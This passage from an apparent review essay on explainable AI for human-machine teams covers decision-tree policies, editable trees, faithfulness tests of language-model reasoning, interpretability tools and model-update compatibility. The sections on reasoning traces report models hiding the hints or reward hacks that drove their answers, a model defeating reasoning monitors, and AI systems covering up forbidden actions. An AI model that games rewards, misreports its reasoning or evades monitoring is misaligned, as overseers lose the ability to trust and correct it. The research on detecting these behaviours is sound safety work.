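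*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) used the same rounding trick on standard control problems. To measure how much performance is lost by using a readable tree, the researchers compared their trees with neural networks and with trees copied from networks by a simplified version of VIPER. Higher scores are better.

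| Task | Network | Tree trained directly | Tree copied from network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 500 | 500 | 476 |
| Swing up a two-part arm | −72 | −80 | −75 |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Swing up a pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 |
| Land a spacecraft | 241 | −57 | −150 |

The directly trained trees almost matched the networks on three tasks but did much worse on the spacecraft task. They averaged about 50 nodes, against 292 for the copies in the table. In one grid world with lava, the tree did better than the network (0.953 against 0.760). Marton and colleagues think trees suit problems made of distinct categories better than problems of physical motion. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which uses a different training method, also found that small trees sometimes do as well as networks.

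So Rudin is right that the trade-off isn't universal, but it exists for some tasks, and landing a spacecraft is closer to most operators' work than balancing a pole. Developers can at least test whether it affects their task without much extra training time. Marton and colleagues report that training a tree takes almost the same time as training a network, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that the method works with any gradient-based reinforcement-learning procedure.

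Marton and colleagues also show what reading a policy can reveal. They trained an agent to cross a room with lava in it and reach a goal in the top right corner. It succeeded consistently, but its decision tree showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Agents with unreadable policies had the same fault, but to find it, someone would have had to think of moving the goal. After retraining with random positions, the tree included tests for the goal, and the agent could solve the new rooms. An operator deciding what to delegate to a vehicle needs this kind of warning before the vehicle meets a road that differs from the ones in training.

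### Building a house with a readable robot

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* describes two experiments in the game Minecraft in which, unlike in Marton's, people had to read a tree while doing something else. A person and a robot worked together on a house made of 89 pieces. The robot gathered materials, made some of the parts and left the surplus in a shared chest, but only the person could build the house.

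The robot used two small trees with four leaves each. One predicted what the person was doing, and the other used this prediction to choose the robot's next action. The researchers wrote both trees by hand, as stand-ins for learned ones, and tuned them in a pilot study with 30 people. The experiments therefore test how people use a readable policy, not whether training can produce a good one.

The first experiment measured situation awareness. Forty-eight people watched three recordings of about ten minutes each. One had no explanation. Another had a status message, a short phrase giving the robot's current action and its guess about the person, like the subtask announcements that Fernandes and Sardinha tested. The third showed the full trees with the active branches highlighted. The researchers interrupted each recording every two minutes to ask SAGAT questions.

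| Level of awareness | Status message | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| 1: perceiving what is happening | no significant gain | no significant gain |
| 2: understanding the robot's decisions | better than no explanation | better than no explanation and better than status |
| 3: predicting what it will do | no significant gain | better than no explanation |

The lack of a gain at level 1 is unsurprising, since everyone could already see the game from the robot's point of view. The improvement in prediction matters more, because several of the techniques in earlier sections failed to produce one. But participants were asked questions whose answers were printed in the trees, such as whether the robot takes account of the wood in the chest and what would have to be true for it to mine cobblestone. People who had just studied the trees therefore had an advantage that might not carry over to less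 direct questions. The participants also had nothing to do except watch.

In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the robot, once with each kind of display. All had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. They believed they were working with three different robots, but the policy was the same each time. Half saw information only about how the robot chose its actions, and the other half also saw its guess about what they were doing.

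Everyone had first built the house alone, and the researchers noticed that these times fell into two clusters. They called the 17 faster builders experts and the other 13 novices. Novices finished significantly sooner with status messages than with no explanation or with the trees. They were not significantly faster with the trees than with no explanation. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without, and slower still when the display included the robot's guess about them.

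The display that produced the best understanding in the first experiment helped nobody build faster in the second. The researchers suggest that experts already had a good enough mental model of a cooperative robot, so reading the display took more attention than it was worth. This is plausible, but the workload questionnaire showed no significant differences between the displays. The evidence for separate effects on novices and experts is also fairly weak. The researchers divided the participants after seeing their solo times, the groups were small, and the main differences were significant only at the usual 5% level.

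Participants considered the robot more intelligent, felt closer to it and rated it a better teammate when they saw its trees than when the identical robot gave no explanation. The half who saw only how the robot chose its actions also trusted it more with the trees. Novices and experts gave similar ratings, so a survey alone would have suggested that the trees were a success, even though the experts preferred a display that slowed them down.

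### A cook whose policy the person can rewrite

Paleja and colleagues began their work on Overcooked by playing with a published agent in a kitchen with a counter in the middle, where passing ingredients across the counter saves a lot of walking. When the human player put an ingredient on the counter, the agent stood still for about 80% of the remaining game, and the team scored nothing. When the player copied the agent's circular route around the kitchen, the team scored 40. An explanation might have helped the player adapt to the agent sooner, but the team would still have had to follow the agent's inferior plan.

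The researchers therefore let people edit the tree. Their main experiment used two other kitchens. In the first, a barrier separated the cooks, so they had to pass things to each other. In the second, the cooks could work alone, but soups that mixed onions and tomatoes were worth more and required cooperation.

Fifty people took part, ten in each of five groups, and everyone played four games in each kitchen. The groups differed in the machine they played with and in what happened between games:

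- **Editing:** people could add or remove tests in the machine's tree, change the facts it tested, and change the actions and their probabilities. The tree could grow to 16 leaves, and there was no time limit.
- **Automatic retraining:** the machine trained for five minutes on a model of the person's recent play, then displayed its new tree. If the new policy was worse in simulation, it kept the old one.
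- **Tree visible:** people saw the tree, which never changed.
- **Tree hidden:** people played with the same unchanging tree but never saw it.
- **Neural network:** people played with an unchanging black box, trained with a varied population of artificial partners.

The network was the stronger player from the start. When paired with the artificial partners from training, it averaged 403 points in the first kitchen and 295 in the second, while the tree averaged 315 and 171. In the second kitchen, both did worse than pairs of simple hand-written programs, which scored 408 when they cooperated and 306 when they worked separately.

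The groups with visible and hidden trees worked with the same machine, so comparing them isolates the effect of reading the policy. Paleja and colleagues found no measurable gain from seeing the tree in either kitchen. With ten people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. A policy with two or three leaves may also be so simple that people can work it out by watching.

Editing the tree helped only in the second kitchen. People who could edit it scored significantly higher there than people who could only look at it, and they improved significantly between the first game and the last. The group with automatic retraining also improved over the four games. In the first kitchen, no group improved significantly. The editors' scores fell after the first game and partly recovered later, though several editors beat the best score anyone achieved with the network.

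The network group scored significantly higher than every other group in the first kitchen, and higher than all except the editors in the second. These results don't isolate the effect of readability, because the network already performed better than the tree before anyone joined it and had been trained by a different method. A fair test would need a tree and a network that start out equally good, and Paleja and colleagues could not train such a tree. Their failure is evidence of a trade-off between readability and performance, at least with their methods. In the second kitchen, people working with either kind of learned machine scored well below the 408 achieved by two cooperative hand-written programs.

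The benefit of editing may also partly reflect the low starting point. The tree in the second kitchen was so weak that almost any sensible change might have raised its score, but editing a strong policy could easily make it worse.

### Telling the machine something

Explanations give people information from the machine, and editing lets them send information back. An operator who knows that heavy lorries have churned up the farm track can add a test to the vehicle's tree so that the vehicle avoids it. By only reading the tree, the operator could have learned to expect trouble but not changed the route. In *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, Holder, Huang and colleagues use the term bi-directional transparency for teams in which both the people and the machines can get the information they need about each other, understand it and predict what follows. They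 note that researchers have studied the direction from person to machine much less.

Editing may also improve the person's mental model. In *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), 43 students predicted an AI's judgements about incomes, house prices and heart disease. Some could only read the AI's rules, some could rewrite them, and some could rewrite them with automatic suggestions. Both editing groups predicted the AI's answers better than the readers did. One participant said she knew the rule well because she had created it. But people who replace the machine's reasoning with their own will find it easier to predict, and they haven't necessarily learned anything about how it reasoned before.

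A machine that agrees with its user can still be wrong. In a preliminary study with 14 students, Chen and colleagues found that most of them preferred rules that matched their own logic to more accurate ones from the researchers. Participants also had trouble choosing thresholds, such as the blood pressure at which a patient counts as high-risk. In the main study, people welcomed suggested thresholds, particularly on medical questions, where they knew less. The researchers warn that someone who lacks the relevant knowledge can build a mistake into the AI. The AI would then repeat the mistake, and the person might take this as confirmation.

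Not everyone can edit a tree comfortably either. In the Overcooked experiment, participants gave the editing interface an average usability score of 58, with some scores above 75 and others below 35. People who were familiar with decision trees improved more in the second kitchen. Most participants were engineering students, so a group of nurses or drivers might have found editing harder. Paleja and colleagues suggest letting people describe the changes they want in ordinary language.

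They also propose checking an edited policy, by simulation or formal verification, before the next game. Bastani and colleagues did this when they repaired their Pong player, and the same could work for the vehicle. Suppose an operator adds a rule at the top of the tree that the vehicle must stop when fuel falls below a tenth of a tank. A program with a model of the route could check whether the new rule could ever make the vehicle stop in a ford, and the operator could correct the rule before the vehicle set out.

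## Language models that explain themselves, and how their accounts are checked

A language model will write a paragraph of English about any decision it makes, and a nurse or a driver who would struggle to edit a decision tree can read it. But the model can also write a convincing reason for an answer it reached in some other way.

An intelligence analyst might give a language-model agent access to shipping records and ask it whether to flag a cargo ship for inspection. The agent searches the records, writes some reasoning and recommends flagging the ship. The analyst may then have three texts to read: a justification written after the answer, the reasoning trace written before it, and a log of what the agent did.

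### Justifications, traces and logs

When the analyst asks why the model flagged the ship, the model writes a justification. It might write that the ship's transponder was off for six hours, which the analyst can check against the records. But the model produces this justification as it produces any other text, by predicting likely words from the conversation so far, and it could probably have justified clearing the ship just as well. The justification can even come from a different model than the one that gave the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had one model answer exam questions and another write the justifications, for an experiment described below.

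A model's explanation of its own mistakes can also be unreliable. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing an author's age. It compared each model's explanation of an error with the same model's accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and found that the explanation could conflict with those results. An analyst who asks a model what went wrong may therefore learn a lesson that doesn't apply to the next case.

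A reasoning trace has a better claim to be an explanation, because it comes before the answer and can affect it. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next word, so the model can use the trace to hold the intermediate results of a long calculation. The trace can also contain things that the answer leaves out. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes an OpenAI study of how often six models wrote in their traces that they suspected they were being tested. In one test they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in samples of real use.

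Operators often can't read the trace itself. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary. If the summary of the shipping case doesn't mention the transponder, the analyst can't tell whether the trace did.

The software that connects the model to its tools logs each search, each file the agent opened and each command it sent. If the agent never opened the transponder records, the log will show that its justification didn't come from them. But opening a file doesn't prove that its contents affected the answer, and the log doesn't include the agent's reasons. The log is also less reliable if the agent can alter it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions attempts by AI systems to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

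### Planting a hint

To test whether a model's account is faithful, researchers introduce an influence they control and look for it in the text:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint such as a note that an expert favours option D.
3. They keep the cases in which the answer changes to D.
4. They check whether the model's text mentions the note.

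In the shipping case, the hint could be a senior officer's comment in the file that the ship is "probably smuggling". If the agent flags the ship only when the comment is there, but writes only about the transponder, its account leaves out something that decided the answer.

Some answers would have changed without the hint, because models often give different answers when asked twice. For example, a model might answer 100 questions with four options each. After the hint, 30 answers switch to the hinted option and 10 switch to one of the other two. Chance switches should spread evenly across the three options, so about 5 of the 30 were probably due to chance, and the hint caused about 25. If the text mentions the hint in 5 cases, the disclosure rate is about 5 in 25, or 20%.

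*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) made this kind of test well known. It tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which were prompted to write out their reasoning. In one version, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was A. The models picked up the pattern and chose A for new questions too, then wrote reasoning that defended A on other grounds. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks.

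Later models learned to reason at length before answering, and some researchers hoped this would make their traces more faithful. Anthropic tested two of these models in April 2025. According to Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning the hint.

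The hint test can fail to distinguish a trace that leaves out a hint from one that invents a reason. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the steps in a trace without being mentioned. An agent that read the officer's comment might look harder for signs of smuggling, find the transponder gap and give it as the reason. That account would be incomplete, but the gap would have contributed to the decision. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Rates such as 25% are therefore better evidence that traces leave things out than that the rest of the text is made up.

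Some omissions are harder to spot than a missing hint. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classifies the traces three models produced when they departed from an instruction to stay faithful to their sources. GPT-4o's traces typically discussed the documents' structure and never mentioned the departure. Claude Sonnet's traces more often contained a responsible-looking safety assessment in place of the assigned task. A reader would notice the substitution only by comparing the trace with the original instruction. Encouragingly, when a model reasoned explicitly towards following its sources, it almost always followed them.

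Researchers can also test whether the answer depends on the trace. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) does this by making a model unlearn a step and checking whether its answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the step may not have contributed to it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses the term "epiphenomenal" for reasoning that accompanies an answer without helping to cause it.

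The same check would suit robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction and output motor commands. Some of these models also write a plan before the robot moves. A model can learn to write sensible plans without learning to follow them, so the plan might be to go round the left side of a pallet while the commands steer the robot to the right. A developer could keep the camera image fixed, change "left" to "right" in the plan, and see whether the movement changes. The messages from the Overcooked agent at least named the subtask that controlled its next step. A robot's plan isn't guaranteed to do even that, and a nearby operator may discover the mismatch only when the robot moves.

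### Google's accidental penalty

If models hide shortcuts from their traces, developers might be tempted to penalise the traces in which shortcuts appear. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when Google did this by accident, because a penalty for reward hacking also reached the model's written reasoning. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing the task as its designers intended. For example, a program might pass its tests by recognising them, without solving the general problem.

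Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

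A rough calculation shows how misleading the 61% would have been on its own. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A developer who searched the traces for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

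Google also examined a comparable run in which the model's thoughts were no longer visible. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. But this was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. They also don't show how strong a penalty has to be before a model begins to hide things.

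thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the report on Google's policy of avoiding training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. The review adds that Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has an incentive to, but that doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. A reasoning trace is therefore more likely to be informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. The analyst's question about the ship may be easy enough for the model to answer without one.

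### When extra reasoning misleads the reviewer

Even an accurate trace can make a reviewer's decision worse. The UK's AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, review records of another, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulated security exercise. According to Exame, the reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the log of actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning trace.

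A plausible cause of the drop is that the trace contained innocent reasons for actions that looked suspicious in the log. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the drop or give the number of records, so the result is more useful as a warning than as an estimate. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models, which the institute believes made its evaluation less effective. The institute also warns that models from the same family may have the same blind spots. In other tests, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reading the reasoning sometimes exposed problems that the actions alone did not.

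Long records of procedure can make reviewers too suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analyses 4,551 judgements by language models that checked whether work complied with a set of rules. The models could always see the evidence of any error. Elaborate records of the steps taken did not make them miss errors, but did make some of them confidently reject correct work. A single label removed part of this effect, but the rest, which was excess suspicion, remained.

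These reviewers were all language models, and a tired analyst may react differently. Still, the two results are a reason for a designer to test the log alone before adding the trace to the screen. An analyst could also read the log first, form a view of what the agent did, and only then read the agent's account.

### Checking the account against the network's activity

A more direct check is to look inside the language model while it answers. At each step, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Researchers have four main ways to turn these numbers into something a person can read.

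**Probes** look for one thing the researcher has chosen in advance. To build one, a researcher collects activations from many examples, such as cases where the model used an officer's comment and cases where it didn't, and fits a simple classifier to them. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability with the same smooth curve that Paleja and colleagues used for the tests in their trees. If the probability is 0.95 for the shipping case but the trace doesn't mention the comment, the analyst has reason to doubt the trace. A probe can be quick enough to run all the time, but it shows only that the information is present in the network, and the model might not have used it. To find out whether it did, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

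**Sparse features** are meant to reveal concepts that nobody chose in advance. Reading single units of the network rarely works because, as researchers explain in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, networks often seem to pack many unrelated concepts into one neuron. Software can instead learn a large dictionary of patterns, d₁, d₂ and so on, and rebuild each list of activations from a few of them. It minimises

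‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where h is the list of activations and fᵢ is how strongly pattern i is active. The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second makes it costly to use many patterns at once, and λ sets that cost. Researchers then look at texts where a pattern is strongly active and give it a name, such as "smuggling". The name is a person's or another model's guess, and the dictionary never captures everything.

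**Attribution graphs** show how features affected one another as a model produced a particular answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used them to study how a model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, and another worked out that it must end in 5. When asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school. This explanation sounded sensible, but the graph showed a different method. However, such a graph describes a simplified stand-in for the network, so Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies here too. Reading a graph also takes an expert far longer than an analyst has for each ship.

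**Translation into text** is the closest of the four to something an operator could use. A tool called the Jacobian lens turns activations in the middle layers into words for the concepts they represent. It measures how a small change in each activation would affect what follows, and averages these effects over many positions in text. This gives one table of numbers per layer, which converts any new set of activations into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version. Some positions give very noisy measurements, so they sort the activations into clusters and mostly discard the clusters that give poor results. In their tests, the new lens more reliably found the intermediate concepts a model used in its reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary.

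Anthropic has also trained language models to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. An analyst could in principle ask such a model whether the officer's comment had affected the recommendation. But the reply would also be fluent text from a language model, so someone would first have to test the model on cases where the correct answer is known. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) similarly puts a model's computation into words to detect unfaithful reasoning.

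Lindsey's update, published on December 3, 2026, describes Anthropic's progress on this work. For years, its interpretability team tried to explain completely how neural networks work, which proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey thinks translating internal activity into text is tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that do this. But the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, which it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

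One reason for the hurry is that written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps.

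The uses Lindsey describes are jobs for a developer: catching bad behaviour in training and deployment, finding its causes, and predicting the effects of training. An operator would need much more than the same readout. The analyst, for example, would have to know how often the tool raises false alarms on shipping cases, and what to do when it contradicts the trace. The experiments described next don't settle what an operator would need, because none of their participants saw a language model's internals.

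### People judging answers they couldn't check

Palod and colleagues tested what people do with explanations when they can't work out the answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them right, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

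The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The table shows how often each group accepted right and wrong answers. The figures for wrong answers follow from the accuracy Palod and colleagues report.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
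| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Justification | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues' table only partly supports their conclusion that traces and justifications persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A justification did increase acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But the trace increased acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by only 2, and people who saw it judged as accurately as those who saw arguments on both sides. False trust, which the researchers measure as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation (47.3%).

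The two best groups were correct about 7 percentage points more often than the group with no explanation, but each group made fewer than 200 judgements, so chance could easily have produced that difference. The most useful result for a designer is the difference in how people reached 60%. Where accepting a wrong answer is harmful, arguments for and against would be the safer choice, because people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers.

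Traces and summaries seemed most helpful to people who were familiar with a problem, while arguments for and against seemed most helpful to people who doubted they could solve it. Participants rated the trace and its summary as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although both are meant to show this.

### Fluent reasons and bare probabilities

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared written explanations with a simpler display of the model's probability for each possible answer. In the first task, a visual puzzle, people chose which of eight pictures completed a three-by-three pattern.

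In a first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, with a chance to change their minds at each stage. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale when they saw the explanation.

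The second experiment divided 100 students into five groups, one of which had no help. Everyone worked on ten hard puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them. A third experiment used the same design with logic questions from the US law school admission test and 80 students in four groups. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| What people saw | Visual puzzles | Law school questions |
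|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6 | not tested |
| AI's answer | 53.5 | 48.5 |
| Answer and heat map | 55.0 | not tested |
| Answer and expert's explanation | not tested | 55.5 |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 57.0 | 72.5 |
| Answer and probabilities | 60.5 | 47.0 |

On the puzzles, Cohen and colleagues also counted how often people rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one. People who read the language model's explanations did so 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities. Each group had 20 people, and each person saw four wrong answers from the AI, so the groups corrected 13 and 30 out of 80.

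In the first version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues treated this difference as significant and warned that fluent explanations hide errors. However, they reported the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, which are different measures. In the revised version, the differences in recovery between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). They changed the title to *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* and now describe the probabilities only as having the highest observed score. They also note that they didn't calculate the required number of participants in advance. The experiment doesn't establish that explanations hide errors, but it is worth repeating with more people because a gap of 21 points would matter a great deal if it were real.

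The law school questions gave the opposite result. People who read the model's explanations accepted its right answers more often than any other group (89.2%) and also corrected the largest share of its mistakes (47.5%). They answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% for the AI alone. Nobody answered the questions without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether they also did better than people working alone would have.

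Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument is easier to apply to a written question than to a picture. This fits the verification argument, since a reader can compare each step with the text of the question. Another likely reason is that the model's probabilities were worse on the law questions, where it often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. The experiments also used different AI models and kinds of explanation, so they can't separate these causes.

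A rule for dividing the work between the person and the AI scored 69.5% on the puzzles, better than any of the displays. It used the AI's answer when the gap between the AI's two highest probabilities was large enough, and the person's answer otherwise. But Cohen and colleagues calculated this score afterwards from the answers of people who had already seen the probabilities, so it shows what might be possible, not what a new group would achieve.

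### Trivia players and their AI teammates

The participants in these experiments were working outside their expertise, with an AI that was new to them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) instead studied skilled people who played alongside AI systems for several rounds. They ran two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players, some of whom had appeared on national game shows, and 16 AI agents built by other entrants. The questions were written to be hard for both people and machines.

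Before each round, teams chose two agents, knowing them only by nicknames such as "Magicarp". The matches then tested two kinds of reliance. On "tossup" questions, any player or agent could interrupt to answer, and a wrong answer shut out the whole team. Teams could mute an agent, so they had to decide whether to delegate to it before knowing its answer. On "bonus" questions, the players agreed on an answer, then saw two agents' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and gave a final answer.

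Gor and colleagues estimated that eight of the nine teams did better than they would have without muting. One agent interrupted a question about a man with a large head and a multi-coloured hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and its team muted it at once. But teams muted too late in 73% of cases, often after the agent had already lost them points, and too early in 18%.

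On the bonus questions, the players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and a randomly chosen agent's answers 59.4%. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, above the 77.6% they would have scored by picking the better agent for each question. Teams gave up a right answer for an agent's wrong one only 1.7% of the time, and failed to adopt a right answer from an agent 3.9% of the time. But when one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to the other agent's right answer in 64.5% of cases.

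Explanations seemed to play a small part in this success. One of the researchers used video recordings to note what teams mentioned when they revised an answer. Teams mentioned agreement between the agents in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, explanations in 4.4% and confidence scores in 2.2%. Decisions based on confidence scores were right only 52.3% of the time. On one periodic table question, an agent reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic error and answered "carbon" with 93% confidence. The other agent correctly answered "nitrogen" with 87% confidence. The players had already worked out that the answer was nitrogen and kept it.

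Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations to see which correlated with right answers and which with players' choices. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question, as rated by a language model, were the better signs that an answer was right. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording. Citing evidence from the question was the only feature that ranked high for both. Players were also 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues. In one match, an agent agreed with the players at 95% confidence and another disagreed at 80%. The players switched to the second agent's answer, which was right, because they trusted its citation more.

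Nobody assigned these explanations at random, so agents that cited clues may also have been better at trivia or had easier questions. The players did get better at choosing between agents. When the two agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early in the tournament and 75.0% by the end. By then they had seen many of the agents' answers and explanations, and the study doesn't show how much they learned from each.

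## Explaining what changed when the machine learns again

The trivia players got better at choosing between agents after seeing many of their answers. If the builders had retrained the agents halfway through the tournament, some of what the players had learned would have become wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes how this could happen in a hospital. A doctor uses a system that predicts, with 95% accuracy, whether a discharged patient will be readmitted. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate overall but makes errors on elderly patients, so the doctor now trusts it in cases where she should check it.

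Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls the underlying difficulty update opacity. Even an expert who inspects the system can't tell why the current version gives one output when the previous version gave another for the same input. Feature scores don't solve this, because they explain one version at a time. A heat map of the new version's diagnosis might look sensible to the doctor without showing that last month's version would have given a different diagnosis.

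### How an operator's knowledge goes out of date

A planned update happens at a known time. Developers retrain the vehicle on last season's missions, test it and release it. Someone can therefore brief the operators, and the developers can compare the new version with the old one.

Continuous learning gives them no such moment. If the vehicle becomes slightly more cautious about soft ground every day, an operator may miss a change they would have noticed had it been sudden. Developers would have to save copies of the model along the way and compare today's version with, say, the one the operator trained on. Hatherley adds that copies at different sites can start to behave differently if each learns from local data. A doctor who works at two hospitals might then get different diagnoses for patients with identical symptoms.

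An operator's knowledge can also go out of date when the model hasn't changed. Hatherley's examples of this problem, known as dataset shift, include a hospital that replaces its record-keeping software and a neighbourhood whose residents change. A vehicle trained in summer may be less reliable in its first winter. Comparing versions of the model won't reveal the problem, because there is only one, so the operator needs a warning that current conditions differ from those in training. Developers often respond to dataset shift by retraining the model, but the operator's knowledge can then go out of date because the model has changed.

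### Old successes that turn into errors

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves the old version's successes with a compatibility score:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

Suppose the old version was right on 80 cases out of 100, and the new one is right on 90, but those 90 include only 70 of the original 80. The score is 70/80, or 0.875. The new version corrects all 20 old errors, but it is wrong on ten cases where the operator had learned to accept the machine's advice.

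A score of 0.875 is the lowest possible with these accuracies, because all ten of the new version's errors fall on the 80 cases the old version got right. If the errors had fallen at random, about eight would have been among those 80, for a score of 0.9. A compatibility score, even one that sounds high, therefore means little unless one also knows how accurate the new version is.

To see what the ten errors could cost, suppose the operator earns 4 cents for accepting right advice, loses 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earns nothing for working out the answer alone. The table shows the earnings from 100 cases.

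| What the operator accepts | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| The 80 cases the old version got right | $3.20 | $1.20 |
| Everything | $0.00 | $2.00 |
| Only what the current version gets right | $3.20 | $3.60 |

An operator who knew the old version perfectly, and hasn't yet adjusted, now earns less than someone who accepts everything.

Bansal and colleagues used these payoffs in an experiment with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The researchers assigned the defects at random, so nobody could learn to spot them. The workers saw the result of each decision, so they could learn when Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

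Marvin was right 80% of the time for the first 75 objects and 85% of the time for the next 75. For some workers, the update was compatible and only narrowed the errors, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares. For others, it was incompatible, and Marvin began to make mistakes on objects it used to get right. Compared with having no update, workers scored higher with the compatible update but lower with the incompatible one, even though Marvin had become more accurate. The performance of workers who got the incompatible update fell at first, then stabilised as they learned the new pattern of errors.

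This is good evidence that improving a machine can make the people and machine perform worse as a team, but the size of the effect will differ elsewhere. The workers in the game got feedback immediately, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a patient was readmitted, and so would take longer to adjust. But a doctor can sometimes use medical knowledge to recognise bad advice, while the game prevented workers from using outside knowledge in this way.

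### Training the new version to keep old successes

Ordinary retraining does little to protect compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Every classifier improved, but compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so a mature system would probably change less.

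They then added a penalty for new errors to the quantity that training minimises:

L_new = L + λD

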